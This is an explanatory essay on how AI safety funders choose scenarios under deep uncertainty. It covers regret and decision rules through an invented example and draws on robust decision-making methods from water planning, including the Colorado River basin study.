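# How the choice of scenarios biases AI safety strategy under deep uncertainty

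## What do planners mean by deep uncertainty, scenarios and regret?

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, accident or the systems' own behaviour. The governments, foundations and companies that fund it must choose among research, regulation and other projects without agreed odds for what AI will do or when. Planners in water supply, climate policy and defence have long faced such decisions, and most of the vocabulary for discussing them comes from those fields.

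Suppose a foundation has a fixed budget for AI safety. Its staff describe what they expect to happen over the next ten years and the catastrophe they most fear, then fund the grants that do best across those two cases. They don't consider which grants would help if AI turned out easier to control than feared, if it came later, or if governments were able to handle it. Two-case planning means judging strategies only by the most likely and the worst scenarios. It may lead AI safety funders to underinvest in options that are valuable mainly when things go well. No known study tests that claim directly on AI strategies, so the case for it rests on evidence from other fields, arguments about AI, and worked examples.

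### Deep uncertainty

An insurer that covers a hundred thousand cars knows from past claims roughly how many will crash, though not which ones. In 1921, the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for cases like this, where one can calculate the odds, and "uncertainty" for cases where one can't. Under risk, a planner can multiply the value of each possible outcome of an option by its probability, add up the results, and choose the option with the highest total.

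That procedure stops being useful when the parties disagree about the odds. Suppose the foundation is choosing between two grants. Grant A is worth 100 if AI goes well and nothing if it goes badly, while grant B is worth 40 either way. An adviser who puts the chance of a bad outcome at 10% values A at 90 and recommends it. Another who puts the chance at 70% values A at 30 and recommends B. Both calculations are correct, but the foundation still doesn't know which grant to fund.

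*Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, an overview from the American policy research organisation RAND, defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, how the main forces in a system relate to one another, what probabilities to attach to the key variables, or how to value the possible outcomes. According to RAND, ignoring deep uncertainty can lead to overconfidence, "missed opportunities" and policies that fail when something surprising happens.

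A water project in Australia shows these disagreements in practice. *Beyond the traditional paradigm of water resources management* (Wu, Eamen and colleagues, 2025) describes an effort to find the best mix of reservoirs and rivers, desalinated seawater, recycled wastewater and stormwater for supplying Greater Adelaide. The analysts were unsure how climate change would affect rainfall and demand. They also had to decide what to include in the system, and left out groundwater and rooftop rainwater for political or technical reasons. The public objected to drinking recycled wastewater or stormwater, however efficient those sources were, so the project limited both to other uses. All three issues changed which mix came out best, and better rainfall forecasts would have helped only with the first.

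AI safety has counterparts to all of this. Researchers disagree about whether today's training methods will keep working on much more capable systems, about the probability of disaster, and about how to weigh a small chance of extinction against large and likely benefits. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a project proposal on the forum LessWrong, classifies AI governance as a problem of deep uncertainty and warns against preparing extensively for only the one to three most likely scenarios. The proposal doesn't test that warning, and it lists the claim that AI governance is too complex for traditional scenario planning as an assumption worth checking. The classification still seems sound, because researchers disagree about the odds even though forecasts about AI are plentiful.

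Deep uncertainty differs from total ignorance because a planner who cannot say how likely a future is can often still say what would follow from it and which strategies would do well in it.

### Futures, scenarios and strategies

A future is one complete way things could turn out, including the facts the planner does not control. A strategy is a course of action the planner can compare with others across futures. A scenario is a future somebody has picked out for analysis. Ten uncertain factors with two possible values each produce 1,024 futures, so a planning team that discusses four scenarios leaves out 1,020 of them. Planners cannot avoid this selection, so the concern is whether it systematically favors some kinds of futures over others.

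*Scenario types and techniques* (2006), a guide by Börjeson and colleagues, describes "scenario" as a basic but contested term that can mean either a future state or the path to it. The guide sorts scenario studies by which of three questions the user wants answered, and Aalto University's teaching material gives the three types their usual names. Predictive scenarios answer "what will happen?", often by extending trends. Explorative scenarios answer "what can happen?" by starting from the present and varying the things that could drive change. Normative scenarios start from a target and work back to the steps that would reach it.

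Two-case planning combines a predictive scenario, the most likely case, with an explorative one, the worst case. It leaves out a second explorative scenario, in which the world turns out better than expected for reasons outside the planner's control. A normative scenario does not fill that gap, even when its target is a good outcome, because it describes what the planner wants to bring about. A foundation that maps out how to reach safe AI by 2040, for example, has still not considered what it should have funded if safety turns out to need much less effort than it thought.

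When planners test strategies against several scenarios, they rarely find one that is best in all of them. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, an essay on the approach of the research group Convergence Analysis ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), says that a given strategy is more likely to work in some scenarios than in all of them. It proposes deciding which group of scenarios is more likely. Under deep uncertainty, that brings back the disagreement that the scenarios were supposed to avoid. Planners can instead ask how much they would lose with each strategy if it turned out to be the wrong one.

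### Regret

Regret measures that loss. For a strategy *s* in a future *f*,

regret(*s*, *f*) = best value attainable in *f* − value of *s* in *f*.

If the best available strategy would be worth 90 in some future and the chosen one would be worth 60, the regret is 90 − 60 = 30. Regret is never negative, and it is zero for the strategy that does best in that future. Bonanno (2021), in *Minimax regret with imperfect ex-post knowledge of the state*, works through a small example with sums of money. He calls strategies "actions" and futures "states", meaning external facts that the chooser cannot control. The regrets are in brackets.

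| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | $10 (0) | $10 (20) | $2 (5) | 20 |
| Action 2 | $1 (9) | $30 (0) | $1 (6) | 9 |
| Action 3 | $4 (6) | $18 (12) | $7 (0) | 12 |

Every action pays at least as much in state 2 as in any other state, but state 2 also has the largest regret in the table. Someone who took action 1 there would receive $10 and forgo another $20. Minimax regret, the rule that picks the action whose largest regret is smallest, selects action 2. Maximin, which picks the action with the best worst-case outcome, selects action 3.

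"Best attainable" here means best among the listed strategies, so adding a new strategy can raise the regret of all the old ones. A future that nobody has listed adds no regret, even if a strategy would do far worse than the best one in that future.

Bonanno treats regret as a feeling, as in ordinary speech, and is mainly concerned with people who never find out which state they were in. A person who takes action 1 and receives $10 cannot tell state 1 from state 2, and so does not know that another action would have paid more. If we count only the regret that the person could be sure of afterwards, the largest regret of action 1 falls from 20 to 5, and the same rule now selects action 1. An AI safety funder could easily end up in this position. If no catastrophe comes, it will be hard to tell whether the spending prevented one or the danger was small all along, and nobody will have a record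 of the opportunities that other grants would have opened. Analysts avoid the problem by calculating regret in advance from a table of this kind.

### The most likely case and the worst case

The US military has the clearest written form of two-case planning. Before an operation, intelligence staff list the enemy's courses of action, meaning the plans it could realistically carry out. Under the U.S. Army manual *Intelligence Preparation of the Battlefield* (2019, amended 2021), they rank all valid courses of action from most to least likely and also identify the one most dangerous to their own side. They develop as many as time allows but, "at a minimum", the most likely and the most dangerous. The commander then approves a plan optimised against the most likely course, with contingency options in case the enemy does something else.

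Doctrine therefore treats the pair as a minimum for staffs short of time. In practice, staffs may do little more than the minimum. Rector (1995), a US Army major, observed in his monograph *Enemy Course of Action Prediction* that planning usually ended with one fully developed friendly plan matched to one enemy course of action, and that any further ones were often skeletal. The division-level planners he interviewed estimated that, on average, they made 84% of their decisions under time pressure.

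The rule has also changed over time. According to Rector's history, Army guidance in 1928 and 1932 had intelligence officers outline the enemy's probable intentions. Colonel Edwin Schwien, an instructor at the Command and General Staff College, argued in 1936 that nobody could positively identify such intentions. He taught officers to list what the enemy was able to do and to strike out only what was physically impossible or made no difference. The 1940 staff manual took a similar approach and permitted estimates of probability only where the information was exceptionally reliable. Staff manuals from 1960 until 1984 returned to prediction, requiring officers to identify the enemy's most likely course of action but never the most dangerous one. A separate intelligence manual required both in its 1994 edition. Rector doubted that the requirement was worth keeping, partly because a capable enemy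 may deliberately choose a plan that looks second-best.

His other objection, which applies fairly well to AI, is that staffs cannot identify the most dangerous enemy plan before they have a plan of their own, because the answer depends on what their own side intends to do. The Army's manual acknowledges this dependence. Similarly, the worst future for a strategy that relies on government licensing (a captured regulator, for example) need not be the worst for a strategy that relies on technical research. A planner who tests every strategy against a single "worst case" is probably using the worst case for only one of them.

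Military writing does have a term for the good case, but it is used as a criticism. *The LDCOA and Strategic Planning* (2009), a blog post about American strategy in Iraq and Afghanistan, coined "least dangerous course of action" for plans that assume the enemy will do whatever suits one's own side. This is a fair criticism of planners who rely on the good case, but it doesn't apply to those who check what a plan would forgo if the good case came about.

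Soldiers can safely skip that check more often than AI funders can, because a force that has prepared for a hard fight and meets a weak enemy will usually still win. A funder who has prepared only for disaster may find that the opportunities of a good future needed years of groundwork that nobody funded. There is no evidence that AI safety planners took the two cases from the Army, and they could easily have arrived at them on their own. The military version is useful mainly because there is a written record of it and of the arguments against it.

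### What counts as a benign world

A benign world is a future better than the planner expects. It can be better in three separate respects.

The first is how hard alignment turns out to be. Alignment is the work of making advanced AI systems reliably do what their developers intend, and alignment difficulty is how much work that takes. Developers train a modern AI system rather than writing its behaviour line by line, adjusting a vast number of internal values until its outputs score well on examples and tests. A system that scores well can still behave in unintended ways in situations the tests did not cover. If alignment is easy, ordinary testing and correction will keep working as systems grow more capable, but if it is hard, those methods will fail at some point, possibly without anyone noticing.

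A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability, such as the ability to do most of the work that people now do at a computer. Two forecasters can give very different dates because they have different levels in mind. Slow arrival means that AI reaches the stated level later than the planner expects, which leaves more time for research and law. But *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* raises the possibility that a slow advance with many competing powers could make conflict between AI systems more likely.

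Finally, scenarios differ in the competence of institutions, meaning whether governments, companies and international bodies notice problems, agree on a response and carry it out. The same proposal gives the example of a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, which makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips. The consequences would depend on whether the United States had stockpiled chips or built its own factories, and on whether the Dutch government would back export controls on chip-making machines.

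A world can be better than expected in some of these respects but not others. For example, alignment might prove easy while AI arrives early and governments handle it badly. If each of the three either is or is not better than expected, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of world, and seven of them are benign in at least one respect. The most likely case and the worst case normally both belong to the eighth kind, in which none of the three is better than expected.

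What counts as "benign" also depends on what the planner expects. If alignment took a decade of hard work, someone who expected it to be impossible would be relieved, while someone who expected it to be routine would be disappointed. For a planner who already thinks catastrophe is the most likely outcome, the most likely case and the worst case are nearly the same, so planning for both is in effect planning for one.

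## How can leaving out good futures change which strategy looks best?

To choose a strategy, a planner needs both a list of futures and a rule that turns each strategy's results in those futures into a single score. Leaving out a good future can change the choice under some rules but not others.

### Six decision rules

Write *v*(*s*, *f*) for the value of strategy *s* in future *f*, and suppose the planner has listed *n* futures.

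| Rule | Score of strategy *s* | Choose the |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | sum over futures of probability × *v*(*s*, *f*) | highest |
| Equal weights (Laplace) | sum over futures of *v*(*s*, *f*), divided by *n* | highest |
| Maximin | lowest *v*(*s*, *f*) in any future | highest |
| Hurwicz | α × highest *v*(*s*, *f*) + (1 − α) × lowest *v*(*s*, *f*) | highest |
| Minimax regret | largest value, over futures, of best *v* in *f* − *v*(*s*, *f*) | lowest |
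| Share of acceptable futures | number of futures where *v*(*s*, *f*) reaches a set threshold, divided by *n* | highest |

Only expected value requires the planner to estimate probabilities. The equal-weights rule sets each probability to 1/*n*, which Sinn (1980) defended as wise for someone who knows nothing about the odds. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, state maximin and minimax regret in the form used here. They trace minimax regret to Leonard Savage, who in 1951 criticised maximin as too pessimistic because it depends only on the worst that can happen. They say decision theory does not rank any of these rules as more intelligent than the others.

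The Hurwicz rule, which the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1951, uses a number α between 0 and 1 to represent how much weight the planner gives the best case. According to the blog post *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), he was mainly interested in the whole family of rules that consider only a strategy's best and worst results. Two-case planning resembles these rules but uses the most likely case instead of the best one.

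A planner can leave out a good future by never listing it or by using a decision rule that discards it. In *Robustness Metrics* (2018), McPhail, Maier and colleagues break decision rules into three steps: convert the results (for example, into regrets or into passes and fails), select which scenarios to count, and combine what remains into one number. For each strategy, equal weights keeps every scenario, Hurwicz keeps two, and maximin keeps one.

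### An invented example

Suppose the foundation is choosing among three strategies. Fortify spends almost all the money on guarding against catastrophe. Harvest spends almost all of it on projects that are useful if AI turns out to be safe and well governed. Mixed divides the money between the two. The values below are invented to show how the rules work.

| | Benign future | Most likely future | Worst future |
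|---|---|---|---|
| Fortify | 55 | 60 | 40 |
| Harvest | 95 | 55 | 15 |
| Mixed | 80 | 58 | 33 |

A two-case planner leaves out the benign future, and Fortify comes first in both of the others. Decision theorists call an option "dominated" if another is at least as good in every listed future and better in at least one, and they agree almost unanimously that planners should discard such options. But Dominitz and Manski warn that a planner whose list of futures is smaller than is realistic will wrongly classify some options as dominated. Here, the planner would misclassify both Harvest and Mixed. The foundation would probably drop them without debating the odds, because no odds on the two listed futures could make either of them the better choice.

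The regrets show what adding the benign future does.

| | Benign | Most likely | Worst | Largest, benign left out | Largest, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fortify | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Harvest | 0 | 5 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Mixed | 15 | 2 | 7 | 7 | 15 |

With two futures, minimax regret selects Fortify, which has no regret. When the third is included, it selects Mixed and ranks Fortify last. The most likely future does not affect this result, since deleting its column would leave the largest regret of each of the three strategies unchanged. Anderson and Zachary (2023) caution planners that minimax rules are sensitive to the choice of a small number of scenarios, and in this table only two scenarios determine the result.

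The other rules do not all follow suit. The scores of the chosen strategies are in brackets.

| Rule | Choice, benign left out | Choice, all three |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | Fortify (50) | Mixed (57) |
| Maximin | Fortify (40) | Fortify (40) |
| Hurwicz, α = 0.5 | Fortify (50) | Mixed (56.5) |
| Minimax regret | Fortify (0) | Mixed (15) |
| Share of futures worth at least 35 | Fortify (2 of 2) | Fortify (3 of 3) |

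With all three futures on the list, the Hurwicz rule selects Fortify if α is below about 0.26, Harvest if it is above about 0.55, and Mixed in between. Without the benign future, it selects Fortify whatever α is. Even a very optimistic planner would then choose the cautious strategy, because the best case on the list would be an ordinary one.

The share of acceptable futures depends on the threshold in a similar way. At a threshold of 35, Fortify's 55 and Harvest's 95 in the benign future both pass, so the extra 40 points make no difference. If the foundation raised the threshold to 70, Fortify would fail in every future, while Harvest and Mixed would each pass in the benign one. This rule suits hard requirements, such as a city not running out of water. It is poor at detecting missed opportunities unless the planner's definition of an acceptable result includes taking them.

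### When the rule itself neglects good futures

Maximin selects Fortify with or without the benign future. It scores each strategy by its lowest value, which for all three is in the worst future, so adding the benign one doesn't change the scores. The same is true of any future in which every strategy does better than its own worst result. A foundation that uses maximin would therefore neglect such futures even if it added many of them to its scenarios, because the neglect comes from the rule.

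*Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (Puppe and Schlag, 2006) gives a starker example. In a bad state, option A yields 0 and option B yields 1. In a good state, A yields 20 and B yields 10. Maximin selects B, which yields 1 more in the bad state but 10 less in the good one, whereas minimax regret selects A.

They also weaken one of the formal arguments for maximin. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, studied decision rules through axioms, general conditions a rule should satisfy. Puppe and Schlag show that if every possible payoff in the good states is higher than every possible payoff in the bad ones, Milnor's axioms for maximin are equally consistent with a rule based only on the good states. The invented example meets this condition, since values run from 15 to 40 in the worst future and from 55 to 95 in the others. A planner who applies maximin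 to it is expressing a preference for caution that these axioms do not require.

The choice of decision rule matters much more often in some cases than in others. McPhail and colleagues counted how often pairs of rules agreed on which of two options was better in three water-planning cases. The cases were 72 ways of expanding southern Adelaide's water supply, 19 ways of operating Lake Como in Italy, and 11 flood-protection plans for a hypothetical Dutch river. Equal weights and minimax regret agreed on at least 89% of pairs in every case. Maximin and minimax regret did too at Lake Como and on the Dutch river, but in Adelaide they agreed on only 46%. Many of the Adelaide options could not meet demand in any year of the worst scenario, so maximin gave them all the same score. An AI safety funder whose worst case was so bad that no strategy helped would likewise be unable to use maximin to choose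 between strategies.

The study kept the scenarios fixed and changed only the rule, so its high rates of agreement don't show that the choice of scenarios is harmless. McPhail and colleagues suggest using regret where planners worry about building expensive infrastructure that nobody turns out to need, which is close to the worry about Fortify. They also class minimax regret, like maximin, as highly risk-averse, because it considers only the largest regret. That label can mislead because Fortify's largest regret is in the benign future, where a planner who minimises regret is guarding against a missed opportunity.

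### How likely must the benign future be?

Leaving a future out of an expected-value calculation has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero. Dominitz and Manski make a similar point about Bayesian planners, who put a probability on every future they list, so that any future not on the list has "zero credibility". Few people who work on AI would say there is no chance of things going better than they expect, but a two-case comparison gives that possibility zero probability.

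How much probability it takes to change the choice depends on the gaps between the strategies. Mixed beats Fortify by 25 in the benign future, and loses to it by 2 in the most likely future and by 7 in the worst. Mixed therefore has the higher expected value when

25 × p(benign) > 2 × p(most likely) + 7 × p(worst).

Mixed overtakes Fortify once the probability of the benign future reaches about 15%, and Harvest overtakes Mixed only at about 41%. Both thresholds assume that the most likely and worst futures share the remaining probability equally.

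Sharing the remaining probability equally among the other futures is an arbitrary assumption, but it does not matter much here. If all of it went to the worst future, the benign future would need a probability of about 22% for Mixed to beat Fortify. If it all went to the most likely one, the benign future would need about 7%. So advisers who disagreed completely about the chance of catastrophe could still agree that Mixed was better, as long as each of them put the benign future above 22%. Someone who put it below 7% could leave it out without changing which of the two strategies looked better.

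Minimax regret has no such threshold, because every future on the list counts in full, however improbable it is. Suppose someone adds a far-fetched fourth future in which AI brings enormous benefits, with Harvest worth 200, Mixed 140 and Fortify 55. The largest regrets become 25 for Harvest, 60 for Mixed and 145 for Fortify, so this one addition moves the choice to Harvest. Dominitz and Manski criticise lists that are too long as well as lists that are too short, because a planner who includes every conceivable state discards credible information. A benign future should have to meet the same standard of plausibility as the worst case.

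When a planner gives every future equal weight, the ranking of strategies can also depend on how finely the planner divides the futures. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, gives an example with two options. The first is worth 8 in one state and 2 in another, while the second is worth 1 and 7. The first option wins with an average of 5 against 4. If the planner splits the second state into two identical ones, the averages become 4 and 5, and the second option wins.

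This could easily happen in AI safety, where people have described many distinct catastrophes and few distinct successes. Suppose the foundation replaced its single worst future with four versions of it (say, a misused system, an accident, a takeover and a war), each with the same values as the original. Equal weights would then favor Fortify again instead of Mixed, even though only the list had changed. The duplicates would not affect minimax regret or maximin. Gustafsson argues that every plausible rule must depend on how the planner divides the futures, and faults minimax regret on other grounds, including that adding an option can change how it ranks the existing ones.

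### When the stakes are higher in the worst future

In the invented example the strategies differ by up to 40 points in the benign future and by up to 25 in the worst. Many AI safety researchers would reject those proportions, since the worst future may include human extinction. Suppose, then, that everything in the worst future matters ten times as much. The values there become 400 for Fortify, 150 for Harvest and 330 for Mixed, and the largest regrets across all three futures are now:

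| | Original values | Worst-future values × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Fortify | 40 | 40 |
| Harvest | 25 | 250 |
| Mixed | 15 | 70 |

Minimax regret selects Fortify again. Fortify's largest regret stays at 40, because it comes from the benign future, while Mixed's regret in the worst future is 7 times the planner's multiple. The two are equal at a multiple of 40/7, or about 5.7, so under this rule the foundation should choose Mixed below that multiple and Fortify above it. A higher multiple also favors Fortify on expected value. With the multiple at ten and the remaining probability shared equally, the benign future would need a probability of about 59%, rather than 15%, before Mixed overtook Fortify.

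The worst future now has the highest numbers in the table, which may look odd. Subtracting 400 from each gives 0, −250 and −70, which looks more like a catastrophe and leaves every regret unchanged. Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, lists this condition among those a rule might satisfy: adding the same amount to every option's value in one state should not change the choice. Equal weights and minimax regret satisfy it, but maximin does not, because it would select Mixed before the subtraction and Fortify afterwards.

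The stakes in a future, then, are how much the choice of strategy matters there, which is separate from how good or bad the future is. A catastrophe that no strategy could prevent or soften has no stakes in this sense, and neither does a benign future that goes well under every strategy. If all three strategies were worth 80 in the benign future, none of them would have any regret there, and Fortify would remain the choice at any multiple. Maskin proposes as a condition that adding states in which all the options do equally well should not affect the decision.

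The bias therefore depends on how much higher the stakes are in the worst future than in the benign one. If they are vastly higher, a planner who leaves out the benign future chooses the same strategy as one who considers all three futures. But that planner can choose the strategy with the largest regret if the stakes are comparable. To tell which situation applies, the planner has to estimate what the strategies would achieve in the benign future. For AI safety, working out how many times higher the stakes are requires a model of what real budgets buy.

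Even minimax regret requires the planner to compare a point in one future with a point in another, as Puppe and Schlag emphasise. Two advisers who agree on every fact could still scale the points differently because they disagree about how much worse extinction is than a missed cure for a disease.

### Strategies that nobody thinks of

The foundation in the example started with three strategies, but in practice someone has to come up with them, and leaving out a future can do harm at that stage too. Bias in comparison arises when planners judge the good options on their list against too narrow a set of futures. Bias in design arises earlier, when planners think up options with only some futures in mind and so never list the ones suited to other futures.

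Regret cannot detect bias in the design of the options, because it compares each strategy only with the others on the list. Suppose the staff considered only the most likely and worst futures when they drew up their options, and came up with Fortify and an even more defensive strategy, Bunker, worth 50 in the benign future, 57 in the most likely and 42 in the worst. A colleague then adds the benign future to the comparison. Fortify is the best listed strategy in that future, at 55, so it has no regret there, and its largest regret in any future is 2. The foundation would conclude that it had checked the good case and found almost nothing to gain. If Harvest had been on the list, the same check would have shown that Fortify had a regret of 40.

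Environmental planners have studied this problem because they often use computers to generate strategies. In one common method, an algorithm searches for the strategies that do best in a single reference scenario, and analysts then test them in many others. *Including robustness considerations in the search phase of Many-Objective Robust Decision Making* (Eker and Kwakkel, 2018) points out that such a search can miss strategies that are slightly worse in the reference scenario but do better across the whole range. Mixed is such a strategy, since it is only 2 points behind Fortify in the most likely future.

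One remedy is to repeat the search in scenarios where the first batch of strategies failed. Eker and Kwakkel object that this "focuses only on severe cases" and neglects variety. On a stylised problem about how much pollution a town should release into a lake, they searched in several deliberately varied scenarios and found more robust strategies and a wider range of trade-offs than the reference scenario alone had produced. However, they drew those scenarios only from cases in which every outcome fell in the worse half of its range. They do not recommend that filter for general use, but it excluded benign futures, which shows that a planner can add a good deal of variety while still considering only bad futures.

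Searching more widely can also produce strategies that do worse in individual scenarios. Bartholomew and Kwakkel (2020), in *On considering robustness in the search phase of Robust Decision Making*, compared three search methods on the same lake problem. Methods that gave more weight to robustness during the search found strategies that performed better when tested across many scenarios but worse in individual reference scenarios.

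Even when planners are already looking for robust designs, the group of scenarios they use in the search can affect which designs they find. *Evaluating the sensitivity of robust water resource interventions to climate change scenarios* reports important differences between reservoir designs for Tanzania's Rufiji basin that were optimised for different groups of climate scenarios.

Planners can reduce bias in design by producing at least one candidate strategy for each future before comparing strategies. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) does this for climate policy, deriving one policy from each of 100 model structures before comparing them by minimax regret. An AI safety funder could do the same by asking applicants, before drawing up a shortlist, what they would do if AI turned out to be easy to control, slow to arrive or well governed.

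## How do planners test a strategy against thousands of futures?

The foundation's table has three strategies and three futures, so someone could fill in its nine values by hand. A real plan may depend on ten or twenty uncertain factors, which combine into too many futures to evaluate by hand. Planners instead build a computer model that calculates a strategy's value in a given future, and they run it thousands of times.

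### Models that explore

The approach grew out of an argument at RAND in the early 1980s over computer simulations of combat. In April 1982 Argentina seized the Falkland Islands, and a British task force set off on a two-month voyage to retake them. Everyone knew which forces each side had. Sceptics at RAND challenged colleagues who believed in the simulations to predict the war before it started. The colleagues declined, saying the models were meant to give insight rather than predictions. The sceptics wondered what use the insight was if nobody trusted the predictions.

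In 1993 Steven Bankes distinguished two uses of a model. A consolidative model combines all the known facts about a system so that, once validated, it can be used as a substitute for the real system. Exploratory modeling means running a model over many combinations of assumptions to see what follows from each, without treating any of them as a prediction. It might show, for example, that a town's reservoir plan fails whenever rainfall drops by a tenth and demand grows by a third. People who disagree about future rainfall can still accept that result, as long as they accept the model.

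### The steps of Robust Decision Making

Robust Decision Making (RDM) applies exploratory modeling to a choice between strategies. Analysts start with a proposed strategy and look for the conditions that would make it fail, whereas conventional analysis requires the parties to agree on how likely each future is before the options are ranked. RAND describes the method as a repeating cycle of framing the decision, evaluating strategies across futures, analysing their vulnerabilities, and comparing the trade-offs.

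Suppose a town plans to enlarge its reservoir and wants to know whether that will be enough until 2050. To frame the decision, its planners list four things:

- the uncertain factors they do not control, such as rainfall and growth in demand
- the actions they could take, such as enlarging the reservoir, repairing leaks or recycling wastewater
- a model that calculates what each action would do under each set of conditions
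- the measures of success, such as cost and the number of years without rationing.

This first step takes a lot of work. Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) point out that the established methods specify these components but give little guidance on how to produce them efficiently. They used a language model, ChatGPT 5.2 Instant, to draft the components and the program code for two hypothetical problems from plain-language descriptions. The drafts became acceptable after people checked and corrected them over a few rounds.

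Next, the planners set a range for each uncertain factor. The town might consider rainfall changes from −20% to +10% and demand growth from zero to 50%. If the planners tried five values for each factor, testing every combination would take 25 runs per strategy with two factors, but almost ten million (5¹⁰) with ten.

Latin hypercube sampling covers the ranges with far fewer runs. To draw 1,000 futures, the analyst cuts each factor's range into 1,000 equal slices and takes one value from each slice. The analyst then shuffles each factor's values separately and matches them up, so that the first future gets the first rainfall value, the first demand value and so on. This covers every slice of every range, whereas purely random draws would leave gaps and clusters. With two factors and five futures, a five-by-five grid would have one future in each row and one in each column. In a 2016 analysis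 of policies for spreading clean-energy technology, Molina-Perez drew 300 such samples of seven technological factors and combined each with 12 climate scenarios, for a total of 3,600 futures.

The analyst does not claim that the sampled futures are equally likely, so failing in 20% of them does not mean a strategy has a 20% chance of failure. If the town had extended its rainfall range further into drought, the percentage would probably have risen even though the climate was the same.

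The computer then runs every strategy in every future. Analysts score the results either as passes and failures against a fixed standard or as regret. An early RDM study used regret to compare carbon taxes alone with carbon taxes plus clean-technology subsidies across 1,611 futures. Taxes alone did best where climate damage was low and new technology spread easily. The combination did best elsewhere, and its regret was fairly small even in the futures that suited taxes alone. Because the study included those favorable futures, analysts could see that they would lose little by preparing for worse ones.

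After finding where a strategy fails, planners revise it and test it again, often against new futures chosen to make it fail. For most of the time the researchers spent writing up the carbon-tax study, they had an algorithm searching for counterexamples to their conclusion. It found no plausible ones.

### Finding the conditions in which a strategy fails

A town council needs a summary to make use of thousands of results. Scenario discovery provides one by searching for a short description of the futures in which a strategy fails. Analysts often use the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), an algorithm that describes those futures as a "box", a set of limits on a few of the uncertain factors.

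PRIM starts with a box that contains every future. It tries cutting a thin slice, often about 5% of the futures in the box, from either end of each factor's range, and makes the cut that leaves failures as the largest share of the remaining futures. It then repeats the process on the smaller box. The method is "patient" because it removes only a little at a time, which limits the damage from one poor cut. The analyst chooses among the resulting boxes by comparing their coverage, which is the share of all failures that fall inside the box, and their density, which is the share of futures inside the box that are failures.

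Suppose the town's reservoir plan fails in 200 of 1,000 futures, and PRIM produces these two boxes among others.

| Box | Futures inside | Failures inside | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainfall falls by more than 2%, demand grows by more than 25% | 300 | 180 | 180/200 = 90% | 180/300 = 60% |
| Rainfall falls by more than 8%, demand grows by more than 30% | 160 | 128 | 128/200 = 64% | 128/160 = 80% |

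The first box contains nearly all the failures but also 120 futures in which the plan works. The second contains only 32 futures in which the plan works but misses 72 failures. Neither box is objectively correct, and the council might reasonably prefer whichever is easier to act on.

Scenarios from such a search have a clear advantage over those a committee thinks up, because anyone with the same data can reproduce them. But even when many of the thousands of futures tested are benign, the search returns only those in which a strategy does badly. A good future can therefore appear only if doing badly includes missing an opportunity. If the town defines failure as running short of water, no box will describe a wet future with low demand. That future can appear if failure instead means spending far more than the best strategy would have spent, because an oversized reservoir would then fail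 in it.

### Letting an algorithm propose the strategies

In basic RDM, people usually supply the strategies. Many-objective RDM gives much of that work to an algorithm, which is useful when the measures of success conflict and there are too many possible designs to list. The algorithm starts with random designs, such as different reservoir sizes and rationing rules, and runs each through the model. It discards any design that another beats or equals on every measure, creates new ones by recombining and slightly altering the rest, and repeats this many times. In the final set of designs, improving one measure means giving up some of another. The planners then test this set across many futures. Four neighbouring cities in North Carolina (Raleigh, Durham, Chapel Hill and Cary) used the method to coordinate their water plans despite having different objectives.

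Traditionally, the algorithm designs strategies for a single reference scenario, usually the planners' best estimate, mainly to save computing time. If the algorithm tries 50,000 designs and each run takes a second, designing for one scenario takes about 14 hours on one processor, while running every design in 1,000 futures would take about 19 months. Planners can divide the work among many processors, but realistic models often take much longer than a second per run.

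The shortcut reintroduces the most likely case into a method meant to reduce reliance on it. It can also cause the design bias that Eker and Kwakkel tried to reduce by searching in several scenarios.

### The Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies nearly 40 million people and more than 4.5 million acres of farmland. A 1922 agreement allots 15 million acre-feet of water a year (an acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres), half to four upstream American states and half to three downstream ones. A 1944 treaty allots another 1.5 million to Mexico. Some projections show the river's flow rising above its historical average, while others show it falling. A RAND team argued that a strategy designed for any single forecast would be "not very useful", in a passage quoted in *Plan for a specific bad news future on the Colorado* (2014), a post on Inkstain, a blog about water in the American West.

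The US Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that manages the Colorado River with the states, began exploring methods for deep uncertainty in a basin study it finished in 2012, according to *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (2022). RAND's *Adapting to a Changing Colorado River* describes how RAND used RDM in that study to identify vulnerabilities and compare groups of projects.

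The analysts combined six demand scenarios and two scenarios for operating the system with many possible river flows, producing 23,508 futures. Some flows came from historical records and evidence of ancient climates, and others from climate models. Reclamation's model simulated each future month by month from 2012 to 2060, including 12 reservoirs with their own operating rules. Two of the main tests were whether the upstream states delivered an average of at least 7.5 million acre-feet a year over any ten-year period, and whether Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, stayed above 1,000 feet.

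Existing management failed in many of these futures. Scenario discovery showed that the downstream states were vulnerable if the river's long-term average flow fell below 15 million acre-feet a year and an eight-year drought averaged less than 13 million. The historical record already included such conditions. The climate projections that led to them were all at least 2°F warmer than the past, but some had up to 5% more rain and snow. A planner who picked scenarios by rainfall alone might have classed those wetter futures as benign.

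The study team replaced the fixed plan with four adaptive ones, each with its own list of projects in order of estimated cost-effectiveness. In the simulations, a manager checked the levels of Lake Mead and Lake Powell and the previous five years of flow, and started the next project on the list whenever these fell below set limits. In futures where the river's supply declined, the two plans that did most to protect Lake Mead cost $5.5 billion to $7.5 billion a year. A plan with more environmentally focused projects protected the lake less well but cost $4.75 billion to $5.25 billion.

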